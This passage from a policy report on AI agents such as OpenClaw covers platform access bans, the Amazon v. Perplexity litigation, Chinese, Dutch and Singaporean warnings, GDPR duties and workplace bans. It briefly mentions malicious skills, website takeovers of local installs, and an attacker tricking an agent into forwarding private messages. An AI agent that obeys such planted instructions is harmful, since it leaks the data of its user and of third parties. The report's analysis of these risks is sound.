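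Meta also has an official service that lets businesses connect software to WhatsApp. Since 15 January 2026, the service's terms have banned companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI assistant. A furniture shop can still use a chatbot to answer customers. OpenAI had to withdraw ChatGPT from WhatsApp, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. Meta said general-purpose assistants strained a system designed for other purposes.

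Competition authorities responded unusually quickly. Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in December 2025, before it took effect. The European Commission opened an investigation the same month and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to order similar temporary measures. In March, Meta offered to readmit rival assistants in Europe for a year, for a fee.

A fee is a bigger obstacle for a volunteer than for OpenAI. These cases concern only the official business service, so they don't give a hobbyist's users a right to connect an agent to a private account.

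### What app stores can see

If Mia makes a phone app for controlling her agent, Apple and Google review it before listing it in their stores. They can check, for example, whether the app needs the camera or the user's location. Apple also requires apps to get permission before sharing personal data with an outside AI company.

However, the app only controls the agent, which runs on the user's computer. Apple forbids iPhone apps to download code that changes what they do, but that rule doesn't cover a program on someone's laptop. Mia could change the agent the day after Apple approves the app without submitting anything new for review. App review therefore protects the phone much better than it protects the user's files and accounts.

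An app store rejection would have little effect on an agent like OpenClaw, because its users can already reach it through Telegram or another chat app that the stores have approved.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Websites can also try to block agents, even when a customer has sent them. The best-known American case is between two large companies, Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity, but the outcome also matters for small developers.

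Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser carries out those instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't welcome, but Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would let Amazon block them.

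Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising automated activity as human browsing. The suit was brought under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity had accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

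On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes how the judge relied on an earlier case that the company Power Ventures lost to Facebook. The appeals court put the order on hold and then overturned it on 4 August.

#### What the appeals court decided

The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The court reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is a tool. Since the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did so directly, the user accessed the site. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals simply for using an AI browser.

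EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, called this the right conclusion. The court also said a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The ruling covers one kind of claim, at an early stage of the case, and doesn't establish that a user's consent overrides a website's refusal. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026) welcomed the result in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* but warned that Perplexity might still lose on other grounds. In the post's comments, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now sue the users.

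Claims based on a website's terms can succeed. Ropes & Gray cites hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn. An appeals court sided with hiQ on the CFAA, but hiQ later lost on breach of contract and accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

For independent developers, the ruling favours agents that run on the user's own computer. If the free version of Mia's agent shops on Amazon from a user's laptop, she is even less involved in the visit than Perplexity was, because none of the data passes through her servers. Her paid, hosted version is riskier because her server would contact Amazon directly, and Ropes & Gray warns that a court might treat that differently.

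#### Where the case stands

On 10 September the appeals court left its August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon amended its complaint in the lower court to accuse Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and to rely more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can show that the judges misunderstood how the assistant worked, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity for long.

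Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, without waiting for a court ruling, after Meta refused its request to stop Muse from shopping on the site. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' logins. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords. Muse's users now saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's terms. A hobbyist whose agent was blocked in the same way would have little chance of changing Amazon's mind, given that Meta couldn't.

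### Quick to use, hard to challenge

Private rules can take effect within a day, while laws such as the Cyber Resilience Act take years. Private rules also work against developers whom no regulator can find, because a model company can cancel a key and a mail provider can block an address without knowing who wrote the tool. This ability would be very useful against a malicious connector.

So far, companies have mostly used this power for purposes other than security. Anthropic and Google both cited the load on their systems, and neither asked OpenClaw to change an unsafe default as a condition of access. A model company could, for instance, offer its flat price only to harnesses that require confirmation before deleting files. That might improve security faster than a law would, but it would also give the company even more control over its competitors.

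The companies also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all restricted outside agents while offering assistants of their own. They had other plausible reasons, so the restrictions don't prove that they meant to harm rivals. A developer who suspects unfair treatment has few options. Competition law mainly restrains companies with a dominant position, and authorities are more likely to act when a restriction affects millions of ChatGPT users than when it affects a connector with 100 users.

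These companies could easily add some basic protections. They could publish a rule before enforcing it, give users a few weeks to adapt unless there is an attack, have a person review appeals, and apply the same security conditions to their own agents. Google's suspensions lacked the first protection for customers who hadn't known about the rule, and Anthropic's repeated changes made it hard to plan.

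Model companies will probably lose some of this power as open models improve. If a user runs a model on their own computer, no company can cut off the agent's access to it. Strict limits may push people toward models that are easier to trick, which would make the same agent less safe. Account providers are harder to avoid. A user can switch an agent from Claude to an open model in minutes, but the agent still needs Google's permission to read a Gmail inbox.

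## China's restrictions on OpenClaw and other limits on users

A government often can't reach the developer of a free tool, who may be anonymous or live abroad, but it can make rules for the people who use it. In 2026 Chinese authorities warned the public about OpenClaw and restricted its use in state offices and banks, while several local governments offered subsidies to companies that adopted it. European data protection law makes companies responsible for what an agent does with their customers' data, but exempts private households. Some employers also banned OpenClaw from work computers.

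### China's public warnings

OpenClaw became popular in China within weeks. The Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista described a setup session Tencent hosted in Shenzhen that drew children and retirees as well as developers.

The industry ministry issued its first warning on 5 February. It said that default or careless settings could expose users to attacks and data leaks, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). On 10 March the national computer emergency team called the default security settings "extremely fragile", as Jiang reported in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). This description was harsh but reasonable, because OpenClaw stored credentials in plain text and its maintainers had fixed two flaws since January that let malicious websites take over a local installation.

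On 11 March the ministry published "six dos and six don'ts", which Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) reproduces in full. Some of this advice could have prevented incidents that had already happened:

- **Install the latest official version.** This protects users from flaws that the maintainers have already fixed.
- **Require confirmation before the agent deletes files or sends data.** An enforced confirmation step might have saved Summer Yue's inbox.
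- **Refuse skills that ask the user to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password.** Anyone can follow this rule without reading code, and it would probably have stopped many of the February attacks on ClawHub.

Other parts of the advice are much harder to follow. The ministry told users to check a skill's code before installing it, but most people can't read code, and most of the malicious skills in VirusTotal's collection contained no malicious code. It also told users not to read untrusted documents, but a mail agent reads whatever strangers send.

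On 22 March the emergency team and an industry association published more guidance. Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* reports that they advised ordinary users to run OpenClaw on a separate device, in a virtual machine or in a container, and to keep private data away from it. Following this advice would limit the damage from almost any flaw but also rule out most of what people want a personal assistant to do.

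### Which Chinese rules were binding

The strictest measures were unpublished internal notices, which Bloomberg described from anonymous sources in a report carried by The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). The notices warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees could not install it on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. Other notices only required prior approval. One source said a ban also covered the families of military personnel.

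Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026). The ministry and the body that supervises state-owned companies did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. The notices probably existed, since Bloomberg had several sources, but outsiders cannot check their exact wording or how many people they covered. Headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* make the policy sound more uniform than it was.

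Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment* records another advisory in April, and the state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported national guidelines on AI agents in May.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Industry ministry's first warning | Advice |
| Early March | Notices to agencies, state-owned companies and banks | Binding on some staff, according to Bloomberg's sources |
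| 10 March | Emergency team's alert | Advice |
| 11 March | "Six dos and six don'ts" | Advice |
| 22 March | Guidance for users, cloud companies and developers | Advice |
| 17 April | Emergency team's further advisory | Advice |
| 8 May | Guidelines on AI agents from three central authorities | Policy guidance, meant to promote agents as well as set standards |

The "six dos and six don'ts" use the word "prohibit" in places, such as in the item on unapproved agents on company networks. But the ministry called the whole text a set of suggestions and included no penalties, so a private person in China who ignored it broke no new rule.

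### Subsidies for the same program

On 7 March, three days before the emergency team's alert, Shenzhen's Longgang district published a draft plan to support OpenClaw businesses. Five other districts followed within a week, according to *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026), an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics.

Under the Longgang District Government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, companies that bought or built OpenClaw systems could recover up to 40% of the cost, to a maximum of 2 million yuan (about $280,000) a year. Developers could receive up to 2 million yuan for contributing important code to international open-source communities or publishing skills useful to local industries. The district also wanted "lobster service zones", named after OpenClaw's logo, where people could have the agent installed for free.

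Few governments offer that much money to people who write open-source agent code. But Longgang's draft rewards new code and skills without mentioning vulnerability fixes, and it sets no security conditions for the subsidies. A Wuxi district's draft did include a security condition, under which cloud platforms offering OpenClaw would have to block its access to sensitive folders, Baptista reported. Longgang's draft left the starting date blank.

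The warnings and subsidies conflict less than they seem. A bank can reasonably forbid staff to install an agent on its internal network while a start-up tests the same agent on a separate server. Government offices weren't avoiding agents altogether, either. Shenzhen Government Online quotes a company whose product, nicknamed "Government Lobster", runs on a government network with existing security controls. Still, a district that pays companies to adopt OpenClaw should require at least the precautions the ministry recommends.

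### The Dutch warning

The Dutch data protection authority warned about OpenClaw and similar agents on 12 February, a week after China's first warning. In April, Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, told parliament that the authority advised being very cautious with experimental agents and not using them on systems that hold private or confidential data.

This advice resembles China's March guidance and has the same drawback, because nearly every mailbox holds private data. Like most of the Chinese measures, it wasn't a ban, but the Dutch authority can fine organisations that fail to protect personal data. A company that ignored the warning and then leaked its customers' mail would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the risk.

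Aerdts also told parliament that Dutch public bodies must assess the impact of an AI system before using it. A government-wide survey in 2025 had found no sign that they often used autonomous assistants.

Singapore's authorities waited until May and gave more practical help. In the case study *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, applies its general framework for AI agents to OpenClaw.

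### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU handle personal data. Its main duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, 71 pages of guidance on how the GDPR applies to agents. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the central point is that the organisation that deploys an agent and decides what it is for remains responsible, even if the agent acts on its own.

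If a travel agency connects Mia's free mail agent to its customers' bookings, the agency is the controller of their data. It must have a lawful reason to use the data, tell customers what it does with it, and protect it. It also needs a contract with the model company that processes the mail on its behalf. It may also have duties as a deployer under the AI Act.

One request to an agent can involve a lot of personal data. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reschedule all client meetings affected by a new travel policy. The agent may search calendars, query other systems and write to clients without a person making a decision at any step.

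If the travel agency had also installed postmark-mcp, the connector would have secretly copied its customers' mail to a stranger. The agency would generally have had to report this to the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering it, and might have had to tell the customers too. The GDPR therefore gives a business a reason to check a hobbyist's tool, even though the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply to the hobbyist. Mia would probably have no GDPR duties for the agency's mail, because her free agent runs on the agency's computers and she never receives the data. She probably would have duties if the agency used her paid hosting service, since the mail would pass through her server.

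#### Private use and other people's messages

The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, which can include private correspondence and keeping an address book. *Data subjects as controllers*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that a private person who uses a chatbot can in principle be a controller, but this exemption often covers them.

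If Lena's agent sorts private messages from her friend Tom, the exemption probably covers her, so she doesn't have to tell him or ask his permission. If an attacker tricks the agent into forwarding the messages, Tom probably has no GDPR claim against Lena, though national privacy law may give him one.

The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for private use. The model company still has duties when it processes Tom's messages, and he may be able to ask the company to give him access to his data or delete it. But he would first have to find out that Lena uses an agent and which model it runs on.

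Lena can lose the exemption without changing any settings. If she works as a freelance designer and lets the agent read clients' emails in the same mailbox, she has the same kind of duties as the travel agency for those emails. In the 2003 Lindqvist case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption doesn't cover publishing personal data on the internet for anyone to read. Lena could therefore lose it if her agent posts Tom's message on a public website. 5 Essex Chambers' *Data law not always plain sailing* (2026) describes a British case that tested the limits of a similar exemption. Two former yacht club committee members fell out over mooring fees, and their quarrel spread from emails and WhatsApp messages to a campaign website.

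### Workplace bans

Employers acted sooner than most regulators. In January Jason Grad warned the 20 employees of his technology start-up to keep the agent off company hardware and "away from work-linked accounts", according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. The rule about accounts matters because an agent on an employee's own laptop can leak work mail as easily as one on an office computer.

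In the same report, a Meta executive said he had warned his team that using OpenClaw on their usual work laptops could get them fired. He thought the program was unpredictable and could cause a privacy breach in an otherwise secure environment, according to Briefly's *Meta and Other Tech Companies Ban OpenClaw Over Cybersecurity Concerns*. He spoke anonymously and about his own team, so his comments don't show that Meta banned OpenClaw company-wide.

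In South Korea, the large technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun (which runs the Karrot marketplace) restricted OpenClaw in early February. Kakao told fnnews (2026) that it had restricted the agent on its internal network and work devices to protect company information.

Other companies looked for a safe way to try OpenClaw. The software company Dubrink bought a separate machine for it and kept that machine disconnected from company systems, according to *OpenClaw Got Banned. Here Is Why That Should Worry You*, a blog post by grith, which is preparing to sell security software for agents. This costs more than a ban, but employees who can experiment openly have less reason to do so in secret.

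#### Did employees obey?

There is little evidence on whether these bans worked. ON2IT (2026), a security vendor, states that 22% of organisations have employees using autonomous agents without the IT department's approval. It took the figure from another publication, and the figure warrants caution because ON2IT sells protection against such risks. The figure also doesn't measure how often employees broke bans, since many organisations may have had no rule on agents.

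Even if the figure is right, it may reflect very few people. If one employee in 100 used an agent without approval, about 22% of companies with 25 employees would have at least one such person, as would almost all companies with 1,000 employees. So even if nearly all employees follow a ban, one agent could still have access to the company's mail.

China's authorities seem to have expected this problem. Under some notices, employees who had already installed OpenClaw had to tell their superiors, so that someone could check the device and perhaps remove the program. Employers can also enforce a ban by blocking installation on work computers and controlling which apps may connect to work accounts. They have much less control over employees who paste work messages into an agent at home.

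### The home user

An organisation's IT department can act on a warning by changing settings to protect everyone who works there, but people using OpenClaw at home have to do this themselves. Advice to run it in a container won't much help someone who doesn't know what one is, and that person may not be able to afford a second computer to run it on.

The warnings don't seem to have stopped many people. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reported that use kept growing despite them. By April, OpenClaw claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). The warnings may have slowed growth or led some users to choose safer settings, but nobody appears to have measured either effect.

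A ban on private use would be hard to justify, because it would stop careful users who accept a risk mainly to themselves, and even harder to enforce, because it would require inspecting people's own computers. Rules for cloud companies seem more promising. All the major Chinese cloud platforms offered to install OpenClaw with one click, so a few companies chose the initial settings for many people. The March guidance advised them to check and secure the machines they rent out. Making that advice binding would protect users who never read a warning, without putting any duty on volunteer developers, but it wouldn't help people who install the program on their own laptops.

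Some of those people paid strangers to install OpenClaw. A Chinese university's safety notice warned that untrustworthy installers could plant malicious programs or steal API keys. Once the official warnings spread, sellers on Chinese resale sites began charging to remove the agent, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). Removing the program doesn't cancel the keys and tokens it used, so an installer who stole them could still read the customer's email.
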